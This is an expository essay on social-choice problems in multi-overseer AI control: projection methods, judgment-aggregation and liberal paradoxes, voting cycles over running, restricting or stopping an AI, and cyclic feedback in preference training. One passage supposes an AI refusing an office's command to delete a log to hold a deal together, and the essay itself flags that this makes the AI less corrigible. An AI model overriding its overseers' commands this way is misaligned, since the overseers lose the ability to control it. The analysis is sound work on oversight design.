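Averaging makes no sense for some choices. An AI can't be half stopped, and treating restricted mode as the midpoint between run and stop would give the regulator in the example its last choice. *Corrigibility*, a reference entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, includes among its research ideas that when a user could have meant either of two things, the AI should ask which one instead of optimising for a mixture. This works when it is unclear what one person meant, but two overseers who have both been clear would just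 repeat their answers.

### Commands that allow a range

Overseers often give a range instead of an exact figure. The regulator might want a spending limit of at most 4, while the developer wants at least 7. The AI could respond to each command by moving to the nearest setting that satisfies it, or staying put if the current setting already does. Mathematicians call this step a projection. There is exactly one nearest setting if the acceptable settings form a closed convex set, meaning that the set includes its boundary and the straight line segment between any two of its points.

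If the ranges overlap, going through the commands repeatedly brings the AI, under mild conditions, to a setting that satisfies everyone. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) reviews what happens when the ranges have no point in common. With the regulator's "at most 4" and the developer's "at least 7", the limit switches between 4 and 7, the closest points in the two ranges, for as long as the commands continue. For any two closed convex sets, if at least one is bounded, the setting also ends up alternating between two closest points, so the size of the oscillation equals the distance between the two overseers' ranges.

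With three overseers, the AI still settles into a repeating pattern, provided that at least one of the sets is bounded. Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved this in 1967. But the pattern can depend on the order of the commands. Suppose the operator asks for at most 5. If the order is regulator, developer, operator, the limit goes to 4, then 7, then 5. In the reverse order, the limit is already at 4 when the AI applies the operator's command, so that command has no effect, and each round ends at 4.

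With two overseers, these repeating patterns are the best compromise in some sense, but whether this is also true with more overseers was an open question for more than forty years. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no single scoring function can define such a compromise when there are at least three overseers and at least two numeric settings. If a function assigns a score to every list of points, one per overseer, its lowest scores cannot be at exactly the repeating patterns for every choice of closed convex sets.

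The proof starts by assuming that such a scoring function exists. In each round, the regulator gives its command first, then the operator, then the developer, who always insists on the point (0, 0). The regulator's step therefore always starts from (0, 0) and leads to the nearest point in its set. If the operator also insists on a single point, the other two overseers' points are fixed, and the score must be lowest at the point in the regulator's set nearest to (0, 0), whatever that set is. Baillon and colleagues show that the score can then depend only on how far the regulator's point is from (0, 0), except perhaps at a countable number of distances. Suppose 2 is not one of these exceptions. If it is, the proof can use another distance greater than 1.

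Now let the operator accept any point between (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let the regulator insist on either (2, 0) or (−2, 0). Since all the second coordinates are zero, write $S(p, r)$ for the score when the operator's point is $p$ and the regulator's is $r$. The operator's step leads to whichever end of its range is nearer the regulator's point, and that end must have the lower score:

1. $S(1, 2)$ is lower than $S(-1, 2)$, because the regulator insists on 2.
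2. $S(-1, 2)$ equals $S(-1, -2)$, because the regulator's points are equally far from zero.
3. $S(-1, -2)$ is lower than $S(1, -2)$, because the regulator insists on −2.
4. $S(1, -2)$ equals $S(1, 2)$, again because the distances are equal.

So $S(1, 2)$ would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible. The scores would have to form a cycle, like the majority's preferences in the running example.

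The theorem means that a designer can't justify the procedure in general by pointing to one fixed quantity that it always minimises, although some scoring function may still fit the pattern for a particular choice of sets. Earlier researchers had tried the obvious candidate for such a fixed quantity, the total distance the setting travels in a round, and found that it failed.

One way to reduce the oscillation is for the AI to move only a fraction $a$ of the way to the nearest acceptable setting for each command. Alvaro De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that, as $a$ shrinks to zero, the repeating settings converge to a least-squares compromise, a point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the overseers' sets. In the example with ranges of at most 4, at least 7 and at most 5, this compromise is 5.33. With $a = 0.1$, each round ends at 5.37 in one order and 5.30 in the other, so both the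 oscillation and the order dependence nearly disappear.

Other mathematicians confirmed the conjecture under various conditions, including when there are only two sets, but Cominetti and colleagues found three sets in three dimensions for which it fails. Two are parallel line segments, and the third is a solid with infinitely many faces that tilt alternately up and down. For any fixed $a$ the AI settles into a single pattern, but as the designer makes $a$ smaller, the pattern's location keeps moving up and down and never approaches one point. In practice this is a weak objection to small steps, because real overseers are unlikely to want anything shaped like that solid, and the points the pattern moves between are all close to equally good compromises.

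The AI could also stop applying the commands in turn and use a method from Baillon and colleagues that keeps one point for each overseer and updates all the points together. Each overseer's new point is the acceptable setting nearest to the average of the other overseers' points. If at least one of the sets is bounded, the points stop moving, and their average is a least-squares compromise. In the example, they settle at 4, 7 and 5, the same values the limit takes in one of the sequential patterns, and their average is 5.33. By the test of counting everything at once, the sequence caused the oscillation.

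The disagreement remains, and a limit of 5.33 breaks all three commands. Small steps have the same drawback. With only the regulator and the developer, and $a = ½$, the limit swings between 5 and 6 and satisfies neither, whereas full steps satisfy one at a time. Missing both targets may be acceptable for a budget that each overseer would like a little higher or lower. But if the regulator's figure is a legal maximum, the AI would break the law all the time instead of half the time.

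## Votes on separate instructions and separate areas of authority

An AI can choose a spending limit between the figures two overseers give, but it can only accept or reject many other instructions. It might therefore break a disputed plan into separate instructions and have its overseers vote yes or no on each. For example, if someone asks the AI for access to a database, the overseers could vote on whether to grant access, whether to adopt a logging policy, and whether to carry out the logging.

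| Instruction | Developer | Operator | Regulator | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access | yes | yes | no | yes, 2–1 |
| If access is granted, log everything | yes | no | yes | yes, 2–1 |
| Log everything | yes | no | no | no, 2–1 |

Each overseer's instructions are consistent. The developer wants access with a full log, and the operator wants access without one. The regulator would refuse access and sees no need for a full log in that case, but it wants a full log if access is granted. The AI cannot follow the majority on every instruction, because it would have to grant access, keep a full log if it grants access, and not keep a full log.

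An AI that checked its instructions two at a time would miss this conflict, because any two of the majority's decisions are compatible. With an odd number of overseers, two majorities always share at least one member, whose own votes are consistent. The latest-wins rule doesn't resolve the conflict either. If "do not log everything" arrives last, it contradicts neither earlier instruction taken alone, so the rule doesn't determine which of them to drop.

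An overseer's answers on access and logging determine its answer on the policy, so there are four consistent sets of answers, and three overseers can answer in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The majority answers contradict each other in six of these (9.4%), when each overseer gives a different one of the three sets of answers in the table. As with majority cycles, the percentage means little unless every set of answers is equally likely.

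Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, another finds only a valid contract, and the third finds only a breach. A majority therefore supports each requirement, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

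### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with another way of counting doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit consider every aggregation rule that meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of consistent and complete answers that the overseers might give.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the overseers swap answers with each other.
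- **Systematicity:** the result for each instruction depends only on which overseers accept it, and in the same way for every instruction.

They prove that no such rule always gives a rational set of decisions. "Rational" here means that for each instruction, the group accepts either the instruction or its opposite, but not both, and that it accepts whatever follows from its other decisions. The theorem applies when there are at least two overseers and the list includes two independent statements and their combination. It applies to the database example because the logging policy forbids exactly one combination, granting access without logging everything.

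The example also contains most of the proof. By anonymity and systematicity, two statements with the same number of supporters must get the same result. "Grant access", the policy and "do not log everything" each have two supporters, so the aggregation rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, it must accept their opposites, which is also a contradiction because the opposite of "grant access" is to refuse access, while the opposite of the policy is to grant access without logging everything.

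To extend this to a larger odd number of overseers, we add pairs in which one member answers as the operator does and the other gives the opposite answer to every question. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so their totals stay equal. With an even number of overseers, half can accept an instruction while the other half accept its opposite, and the rule must then accept both or neither.

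Systematicity is the most questionable condition. It resembles Arrow's independence condition but is stricter, because it also requires treating every question the same way. List and Pettit call it demanding, and most of the remedies below drop it.

Two remedies keep the separate votes on each instruction, and one is to raise the threshold. With *k* yes-or-no questions, accepting only statements with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes prevents contradictions. For three questions this is more than two thirds, the same threshold that prevents a majority cycle among three options. Three overseers would have to be unanimous, and in the example they agree on nothing, so the AI would receive no instruction.

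The other is to rely on the overseers' opinions having a simple pattern. Majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of overseers can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. As with single-peaked preferences, the majority then agrees with the median overseer, whose own answers are consistent. No such line exists in the example, because each overseer disagrees with both of the others on one question. Whichever overseer stands in the middle would separate two who agree on that question. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but discussion is less likely to work on overseers whose jobs require them to disagree.

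### Deciding the instructions in order

An AI could avoid contradictions by settling the questions one at a time. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) describes a procedure in which a group follows the majority vote on each question unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, in which case it adopts that answer. The decisions can never contradict each other, but they can depend on the order of the questions.

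| Question decided last | Answer the earlier decisions imply | What the AI does | Whose answers these are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything? | yes | grants access and logs everything | developer |
| Adopt the policy? | no | grants access without logging everything | operator |
| Grant access? | no | refuses access and does not log everything | regulator |

Each overseer gets everything it wants if the question on which the other two outvote it is decided last. Whoever sets the order of the questions can therefore choose the result, just as whoever sets the order of votes can in a majority cycle.

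The order of votes can determine whether a group does something that every member opposes. In the working version of the paper, List (2002) describes a government with three members who vote on raising spending on education, health and defence. Each increase has two supporters. All three members oppose higher taxes, but they agree that the three increases together would require them. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, approves more money for education and health, and then has to reject the defence increase. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three increases and must raise taxes.

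A member can also exploit a fixed order by voting insincerely. Suppose the government votes on taxes first and defence last, and one member supports both the health and defence increases but cares most about defence. She can defeat the health increase by voting against it, which makes room for the defence increase.

List proves that the order in which questions are decided can reverse the decision on some question exactly when the group's separate verdicts cannot all be true. Combined with the earlier theorem, this means that any way of counting votes that treats all overseers equally, applies to every question alike and always produces an answer will depend on the order in some cases. If the order makes no difference and extra support never counts against a statement, no member can gain by voting insincerely.

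These results apply to an AI that keeps its earlier decisions. An AI could instead accept each new verdict and revise an earlier one to fit, but it would need another rule for choosing which to revise. In the database example, giving up either the access or the policy would restore consistency.

### Voting only on the premises

The designers could decide in advance which questions are premises, let the overseers vote only on those, and have the AI deduce the rest. In the court case, the judges would vote on the contract and the breach, and the defendant would be liable. The group could then give reasons for its decision, and no one could change the result by reordering the questions during a dispute.

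However, someone still has to choose the premises, and each choice in the example favours a different overseer. If access and the policy are the premises, the AI grants access and logs everything. If access and logging are the premises, it grants access without a full log. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which questions come first, and that logic alone does not determine the order.

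There is a reasonable case for using access and logging as the premises, because both are things the AI does and the answers to them always determine whether it has kept to the policy. Using access and the policy as premises can leave logging undecided, because refusing access and adopting the policy implies nothing about it. But if the overseers vote only on access and logging, the AI grants access without a full log, the one combination that two of the three overseers wanted to forbid.

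Voting on premises can override a unanimous group as well as a majority. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise passes by two votes to one. If they voted only on the premises, they would give up the pay rise even though all three wanted to keep it.

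Voting on complete plans would avoid this. But the overseers in the database example favour three different plans, so comparing the plans two at a time could produce a majority cycle.

### Two offices with their own areas

A designer could give each overseer the final decision in its own area instead of having all of them vote on everything. Suppose a company's AI answers to a privacy office and a security office, each with its own server. The AI can keep a full log on the privacy office's server (*x*), keep one on the security office's server (*y*), or keep none (*z*).

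The privacy office prefers no log, but if there must be one, it wants the log on its own server, where it can control who reads it, so it ranks *z* over *x* over *y*. The security office wants a log, preferably on the privacy office's server, where an attacker who broke into the security systems could not alter it, so it ranks *x* over *y* over *z*.

| Choice | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
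| *x* or *z* | privacy office, since this concerns its server | *z* |
| *y* or *z* | security office, since this concerns its server | *y* |
| *x* or *y* | both offices agree | *x* |

The result is a cycle in which *z* ranks above *x*, *x* above *y*, and *y* above *z*. Two overseers are enough to produce this cycle, and neither outvotes the other.

This is the liberal paradox, from the economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen's example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that one man wants to read and another thinks nobody should read. He proved that no aggregation rule can simultaneously handle any rankings, follow unanimous preferences, avoid cycles, and let at least two people each decide between some pair of options.

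For the proof, suppose one overseer decides between A and B and another decides between C and D. The first ranks the options D, A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, D, A. The first overseer therefore puts A above B, and the second puts C above D. Both prefer B to C and D to A, so all four options form a cycle. If the two pairs share an option, as in the logging case, a cycle of three can arise in the same way. If both overseers have authority over the same pair, disagreeing about it is enough to create a cycle.

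The paradox also affects separate instructions. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2004) prove a general version of Sen's theorem that covers both rankings and yes-or-no questions. In a version of the database example without the developer, the operator decides about access and the regulator decides about the logging policy. The operator grants access and the regulator adopts the policy. Together, these decisions imply that the AI should log everything, but both overseers say it should not.

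Dietrich and List also show that the conflict remains under weaker forms of authority. It remains when authority belongs to whole offices and an office gets its way only if all its members agree, or when each overseer has only a veto in its area and the AI needs an answer to every question.

### Waiving or trading authority

The AI could respect both offices' authority and ignore their shared preference. The privacy office rules out *x* and the security office rules out *z*, which leaves *y*, a log on the security office's server. This approach is simple and predictable, and the AI obeys each office within that office's own area, but both offices would rather have *x* than *y*.

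They could get *x* by agreeing that the privacy office will host the log and the security office won't keep one. But once the security office has given up its right to keep a log, the privacy office would do better to delete its own, because it prefers *z* to *x*. The deal holds only if the AI refuses the privacy office's command to delete the log, even though the log is on that office's own server. Refusing the command gives the offices a better outcome but makes the AI less corrigible.

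Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when using it would backfire. If the privacy office uses its authority to replace *x* with *z*, the security office can then replace *z* with *y*, which the privacy office likes less than *x*. The privacy office's right therefore lapses and the AI chooses *x*, as if the two offices had agreed to it. Karni (1976) notes in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that Gibbard's system never conflicts with following unanimous preferences, however people rank the options.

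This solution has drawbacks for an AI, which must know both offices' full rankings and use them to set aside a clear command from the office in charge. It also rewards an office for misreporting its ranking. Suppose the security office actually ranked *x* over *z* over *y*, so that it would rather have no log than one on its own server. If it reported this ranking, the privacy office would keep its right and the AI would choose *z*. By pretending to prefer *y* to *z*, the security office makes the privacy office's right lapse and gets *x*, its favourite.

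Other versions of this idea also weaken what it means to have a right. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* proposes several and concedes that they too have deficiencies, so the choice is between deficiencies, based on which do the least damage. For AI overseers, a voluntary deal with an expiry date seems better than an automatic lapse, because each office knows what it has given up and when it will get it back.

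### Areas that do not interact

A designer could also try to divide the areas of authority so that no conflict can arise. According to Dietrich and List, authority in two areas is sure to be compatible with unanimous decisions only if the questions in those areas do not interact. Two questions interact if, given some set of answers to other questions, an answer to one rules out an answer to the other, even though each would be possible alone.

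Separate servers are not enough to meet this condition. Suppose each office may keep its own full log, so that there can be two logs, one or none. The security office wants both logs. The privacy office wants neither, but wants a copy if the security office keeps a log, so that it can check what the log contains. Both offices therefore accept the rule "if the security office keeps a log, the privacy office keeps a copy". If the security office orders a log on its server and the privacy office orders no log on its own server, an AI that follows both orders breaks a rule that both offices accept.

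The privacy office could avoid the problem by deciding second, after learning about the security office's log, but the result would then depend on which office decided first. The designer could also refuse to let the offices vote on rules that link the two servers. The two decisions would then no longer interact, but the offices could not ask for the link they both want.

The paradox depends on people caring about each other's areas, which the literature calls "nosy" preferences. Sen hoped that people would learn to respect each other's personal choices, which is reasonable for what someone reads at home, but a regulator's job is to care about what the developer and the operator do. Separate areas of authority therefore work best for matters that concern only one overseer, such as the format of its own reports. They cannot settle the choice between run, restrict and stop, because all three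 overseers care about the result.

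## Oscillation, lock-in and deadlock over time

Giving each overseer a separate area of authority can't settle whether the AI runs, so the three overseers have to decide that together, possibly more than once. An agenda ends after a fixed number of votes, but with a running AI, an overseer can move to change its state at any time, so there is no fixed last vote. Suppose a motion takes effect if two of the three overseers support it, and the rankings in the example never change.

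The majority cycle then moves the AI from run to stop, from stop to restrict and from restrict back to run.

If a winning motion comes every four hours, the AI switches states six times a day and returns to its starting state twice, even though no overseer has learned anything or changed its mind. If each switch also takes an hour of downtime, the AI loses six hours a day and spends six hours in each of the three states.

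The AI would switch less often if the overseers proposed changes at random. The current state loses to only one of the other two options, so half of these motions would fail. With one motion every four hours, the AI would average three switches a day and lose three hours to them.

### When every overseer has a veto

Requiring all three votes ends the oscillation, because every possible change has an opponent. The developer blocks any move away from run, the operator any move away from restrict, and the regulator any move away from stop. This deadlock causes lock-in, since the AI stays in whatever state it was in when the rule took effect. Whoever installed the system has then made the decision, perhaps by leaving a default setting alone.

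Deadlock under unanimity doesn't depend on a cycle. If all rankings of three options are equally likely, the chance that *n* overseers all prefer some other option to the current one is

$$\frac{2}{2^n} - \frac{1}{3^n}.$$

For each of the other two options, the chance that all $n$ overseers prefer it to the current one is one in $2^n$. Adding the two chances counts twice the cases in which everyone ranks the current option last, so those cases are subtracted once. A change is possible in 21% of cases with three overseers, 6% with five and 0.4% with nine.

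A designer might let one overseer stop the AI but require two to restart it. This rule can produce oscillation between two options. The regulator stops the AI when it is in restricted mode, the developer and the operator vote to restore restricted mode, and the regulator stops it again. No overseer can consistently support both a change and its reversal, so this oscillation is impossible if the votes required for the two add up to more than the number of overseers. Here, one vote to stop and two to restart add up to three, which is equal to the number of overseers. Requiring all three votes to restart would prevent the oscillation, but in this example the AI would then stop and never restart.

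### Switching costs and waiting periods

A less drastic approach is to penalise each change enough that overseers don't propose it lightly. Whether this works depends on how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose each overseer values an hour in its favourite state at 1, in its last choice at 0, and in its middle choice at *m*, which is between 0 and 1. An hour of downtime is worth 0 to everyone, because the AI can neither work nor be inspected.

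Each switch in the cycle moves one supporter from its middle choice to its favourite. In the switch from run to stop, that supporter is the regulator. If the regulator considers only the four hours until the next motion, staying in run is worth 4*m* to it and switching is worth 3, because the first hour is lost, so it supports the switch only if *m* is below ¾. The operator moves from its last choice to its middle choice, so it gains from the switch whatever the value of *m*.

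If *m* is 0.8 for all three overseers, all three switches fail, and the AI stays in its starting state. The downtime counts equally against every change, so it doesn't help identify the best state. Two overseers still prefer a different state, but one of them doesn't think the change is worth an hour of downtime.

The result changes if the overseers value their middle choices differently. Suppose *m* is 0.8 for the developer and 0.5 for the other two overseers. The switch from restrict to run now fails because it needs the developer's vote, but the other two switches still pass, so the AI ends up in restricted mode from any starting state. Each additional overseer who is satisfied with its middle choice creates another state in which the AI can get stuck. With three such overseers, the AI stays in whichever state it starts in.

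A minimum time between changes works differently. It slows the oscillation and reduces the downtime, but it doesn't stop the cycle.

| Time between changes | Downtime per day | Time to return to the starting state | Overseers support switching if *m* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 0.75 |
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 36 hours | 0.92 |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 3 days | 0.96 |
| 1 week | 9 minutes | 3 weeks | 0.99 |

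The last column shows a side effect of longer waits. Each change lasts longer, so the same hour of downtime matters less and overseers are more willing to switch. With *m* at 0.8, the downtime alone would have kept the AI in one state, but a 12-hour waiting period starts the cycle again. A waiting period also delays every justified correction, and a wait longer than the AI's task is another form of lock-in.

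Exempting stop motions from the wait would reduce the delay in an emergency, but it would favour some overseers over others. With a one-day wait, the AI would spend 24 hours stopped, 24 hours in restricted mode, and then run only until the next stop motion. If that motion came after four hours, the developer would have its favourite state, running, for 4 of every 52 hours.

### Overseers who expect further votes

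So far the overseers have considered only the next motion. In *Condorcet Cycles?*, Roberts (2005) studied voters who consider the whole future. He points out that the Condorcet paradox doesn't by itself imply an endless series of decisions, since it shows only that every option loses to some other option. In his model, the current option faces a randomly chosen challenger in every round, forever. The voters have the same rankings as in the running example, and there is no penalty for switching.

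Each voter gives the next round a weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1 relative to the current one, the round after that $\delta^2$, and so on. A value near 1 means that the voter is patient. If all three have the same *m*, the result depends on how *m* compares with $1 - \delta/2$:

- If *m* is larger, the AI can settle permanently in one state.
- If *m* is smaller, it can go around the usual cycle forever.

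The dividing line is 0.55 when $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.75 when $\delta = 0.5$, so less patient overseers are more likely to oscillate.

Suppose the AI is running and the overseers vote on whether to switch it to restricted mode. The developer ranks running first, but it expects running to lose to stopping in a later round, whereas restricted mode would last. If it values restricted mode highly enough, it therefore votes for the switch. The operator does too, so the switch passes even though running normally beats restricted mode.

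This works only if the overseers expect restricted mode to last. By the same reasoning, run or stop could be permanent if everyone expected that instead. The final state may therefore depend on shared expectations that the rankings don't explain. When the overseers have different values of *m*, only one of them needs to be above the line for the AI to be able to settle in that overseer's middle choice, as it did with switching costs.

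Foresight can also make things worse. Roberts finds that if *m* is below $\delta/2$, the AI may instead cycle in the opposite direction, from run to restrict to stop and back to run. Each change moves the AI to a state that a majority likes less than the one it leaves. When the AI is running, the regulator votes for restricted mode, even though that is its last choice, because it expects stop to come next.

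A waiting period can restart the oscillation here too. Suppose *m* is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.9, so the AI can settle. If the designer makes the rounds three times as long, the weight on the next round falls to $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and the dividing line rises to 0.64. That is above *m*, so the AI can no longer settle. The overseers are just as patient per hour as before, but each temporary gain lasts longer.

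A Condorcet winner doesn't guarantee stability among patient overseers either. If the regulator had the more ordinary ranking of stop over restrict over run, restricted mode would beat both other options. With $\delta = 0.9$, Roberts's result implies that the AI still can't settle in restricted mode if *m* is below 0.55 for the developer and below 0.45 for the regulator. The two would vote together to switch to run, because the developer would get some time at full power and the regulator would expect run to lose to stop soon afterwards.

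For some values, a stable set of expectations exists only if the overseers sometimes vote at random. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and reasons correctly about an endless future. People in the committee experiments learned strategic voting only slowly, which is a reason to doubt that real overseers would manage this. A designer therefore shouldn't count on the overseers' foresight to end a cycle.

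### An option that nobody can undo

If "stop" means deleting the AI, the cycle ends there. Suppose the overseers keep the same rankings and vote sincerely, and a randomly chosen alternative challenges the current state in each round. From run, there is a one-half chance that the challenger is deletion, which wins. Otherwise the challenger is restrict, which loses, and the AI keeps running. From restrict, deletion would lose, so the AI must first switch to run. If $R$ and $S$ are the average numbers of rounds until deletion from run and from restrict, then

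$$R = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}R, \qquad S = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}R.$$

The solution is $R = 2$ and $S = 4$. With one motion every four hours, the overseers would delete a running AI after eight hours on average and a restricted one after sixteen. The chance of deletion within ten rounds is 99.9% for an AI that starts out running and 98.9% for one that starts out restricted.

Deletion wins this process because nobody can reverse it, even though restricted mode would beat it by two votes to one. If switching to restricted mode were irreversible instead, say because it permanently destroyed some component, the AI would end up there, also within an average of two or four rounds.

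A single overseer who looks ahead can prevent the deletion. If the AI is in restricted mode, the developer can refuse to vote for run, because a running AI lasts only two rounds on average before the others delete it. A developer that values restricted mode half as much as run should therefore refuse if it expects the system to be useful for more than four rounds. An overseer who treats the vote as an ordinary choice between two modes will overlook the later deletion.

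Making every decision final would prevent oscillation. In the bargaining model of *The Condorcet paradox revisited*, a randomly selected player may propose one of three options, and the first option to win a majority ends the process. This suits a decision the group needs to make only once. For an AI, finality would prevent the overseers from correcting a mistake.

A better approach is to hold irreversible options to a stricter test. For instance, the AI could delete data only if deletion had beaten every other option in a direct vote. In the earlier example, deletion would fail this test because it does not beat restricted mode. The rule would work only if the designers identified the irreversible options in advance, and they might miss one, such as a long shutdown during which data expired.

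### Charging for each step

The money pump is a well-known argument in philosophy and economics that cyclic preferences are irrational. *Transitivity vs. Intransitivity in decision making process* (2009) lists it among the main arguments on the subject. Suppose one person prefers stop to run, restrict to stop, and run to restrict. Starting with run, they would pay a dollar to switch to stop, another to switch to restrict, and a third to switch back to run. They would end up where they started, three dollars poorer.

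The same thing can happen to the three overseers. Suppose a hosting company charges \$2 for a switch, and the two overseers who vote for each switch split the bill.

| Switch | Developer pays | Operator pays | Regulator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| run to stop | \$0 | \$1 | \$1 |
| stop to restrict | \$1 | \$1 | \$0 |
| restrict to run | \$1 | \$0 | \$1 |
| Total | \$2 | \$2 | \$2 |

After one round, the AI is running again and every overseer has lost \$2. The group has lost money in the same way as the individual, so in that sense the argument applies to it. The hour of downtime is a similar loss, except that nobody gains from it.

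The argument does not prove that a group is irrational, though. The individual pays for all three switches, and each one undoes an earlier purchase. Each overseer pays only for the two switches it wants, and the other two overseers impose the third. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) distinguishes cycles that are merely intransitive from those that are contradictory. The rules of rock-paper-scissors form a cycle without contradicting each other, and so do the three majority votes.

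A person who notices the pump can refuse the next trade. The overseers may not agree to refuse, because a full round doesn't harm all of them. With *m* at one half, the developer and the regulator would be better off leaving the AI running than paying for a round, but the operator, which ranks run last, gains from it. Even the regulator gains at first by paying to switch from run to stop, and loses only when the later switches follow. Patient voters in Roberts's model can sometimes end the switching without a binding agreement, but less patient ones need a rule that limits their future votes.

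The supporters' gains also limit what the company can charge. With *m* at one half, each supporter of a switch gains half a unit per hour, or two units over four hours if there is no downtime. A supporter whose share of the price is higher than that votes against the switch, and the AI stays where it is. A company that wanted to profit from the cycle would charge slightly less. In practice, nobody who earns money from each switch should control how often the overseers vote.

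### Training on cyclic feedback

Overseers can also influence an AI through training, where a similar oscillation can occur. In a common method, annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The updated model then generates new answers for the next round of comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that averaging annotators' preferences can produce a majority cycle even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Methods that give each answer a single score can't represent the cycle, because scores always put the answers in order.

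Newer methods work directly with the pairwise preferences and look for a Nash equilibrium, here a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these methods, Direct Nash Optimization, in 2024 experiments. Over three rounds, a small Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, after adjusting for answer length.

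Training may not settle despite this improvement. In theory, each exact update produces a model that beats the previous one, but each option in the cycle from run to stop to restrict and back to run also beats the one before it. The proof of convergence applies to an equal mixture of all the versions produced during training. Tsai and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't cover the practical method, which uses a single version.

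A penalty for moving away from a reference model can make training steadier, much as a penalty for switching does. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) includes such a penalty in a method for diffusion models, which generate images. But developers often update the reference model during training, which can weaken the penalty's steadying effect.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when training fails to settle. They studied three answers in a cycle, each of which beats the next with probability ½ + *a*. The other quantities describe the training:

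- *α* is how closely the reference model follows the current one, from 0 (it never changes) to 1 (it is always the latest version).
- *β* is how strongly the model responds to feedback in each round.
- *λ* is the share of the compared answers that come from the current model and not from a fixed source.

The model could settle on an even mix of the three answers. But if it starts close to that mix without matching it exactly, it oscillates around it indefinitely when

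$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

In each round, the model keeps a fraction *α* of its distance from the even mix, and the cyclic feedback pushes it sideways by $a\beta\lambda/\sqrt{3}$ times that distance. These two components are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the left side of the formula is the square of the factor by which the distance grows or shrinks. If the factor is above 1, the model spirals outwards.

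Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees settling from any starting point. The table applies both conditions to three overseers who judge pairs of answers at random. Each majority is two to one, so *a* is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

| *α* | Always settles if *βλ* is below | Oscillates near the even mix if *βλ* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
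| 1 | no value | 0 |

If the reference is always the latest version, any response to the feedback causes oscillation, but the oscillation can be slow. With *α* and *βλ* both equal to 1, a full cycle near the even mix takes about 65 rounds, so three rounds of training would reveal almost nothing about the oscillation.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used human ratings of answers to build 118 sets of cyclic preferences, each covering four answers, then simulated 3,000 rounds of training. On average, oscillation became stronger as either *α* or *βλ* increased, though not every set oscillated under the same settings. The simulations updated answer probabilities by formula rather than training a language model. The cycles also came partly from the method, which picked a quality such as helpfulness at random for each comparison, so the study doesn't show how often real feedback is cyclic.

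Other update rules can avoid the problem. Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) that under one such rule, the latest version itself converges if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on three answers whose preferences form a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Iterative Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used method, jumped between models that each gave one answer almost every time. Two other methods circled more smoothly. A method that penalised departures from a fixed reference model settled, but not on the equilibrium of the original preferences. This resembles lock-in, because the penalty ended the circling by pulling the result towards the reference.

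Their own method, COMAL, reached the equilibrium, in which the three answers have probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. It keeps the reference model fixed until training settles, then makes the settled model the new reference and repeats. So updating the reference is not a problem if training has settled first.

Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 rounds. One of the methods that had circled in the small example improved quickly at first but fell behind after six rounds, while its answers became much longer. COMAL's best version beat that method's best version in 55.9% of comparisons. This is evidence that COMAL is more stable in practice, but it doesn't show cycling in a real language model, because the decline could have come from overfitting and the experiment did not test whether the feedback contained a cycle.

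A cycle among models doesn't prove that the feedback is cyclic. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with nine answers, numbered from 1 to 9, in which the higher number always wins. One model picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Further training can end this cycle by producing a model that always gives answer 9, which beats all three.

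## What language models do with conflicting instructions

Once a language model is in use, it can receive conflicting instructions within one conversation and has to respond to them at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow when this happens, and defines five levels of authority.

| Level, highest first | Main source of the instructions |
|---|---|
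| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the document or a message of its own |
| Developer | the operator that builds a product on the model |
| User | the person using the product |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override |

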